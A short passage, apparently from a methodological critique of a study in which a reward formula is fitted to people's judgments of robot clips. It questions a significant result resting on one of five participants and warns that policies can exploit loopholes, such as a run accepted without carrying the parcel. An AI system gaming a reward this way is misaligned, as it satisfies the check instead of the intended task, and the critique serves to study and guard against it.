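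The difference in success was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The five success rates in the group without the coefficient averaged 0.20, with a standard error of 0.20. A standard error that large is possible only if one rate was close to 1 and the other four were close to 0. The comparison therefore depends heavily on a single participant. If one of the other four had done as well, the group's average would have doubled.

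The coefficient also measures agreement only on the behavior in the clips. If the robot carries a parcel in every run compared, the formula can match the person's judgments perfectly and still accept a run without one. The pairs should therefore include runs from later rounds, when policies have had more opportunity to find loopholes.
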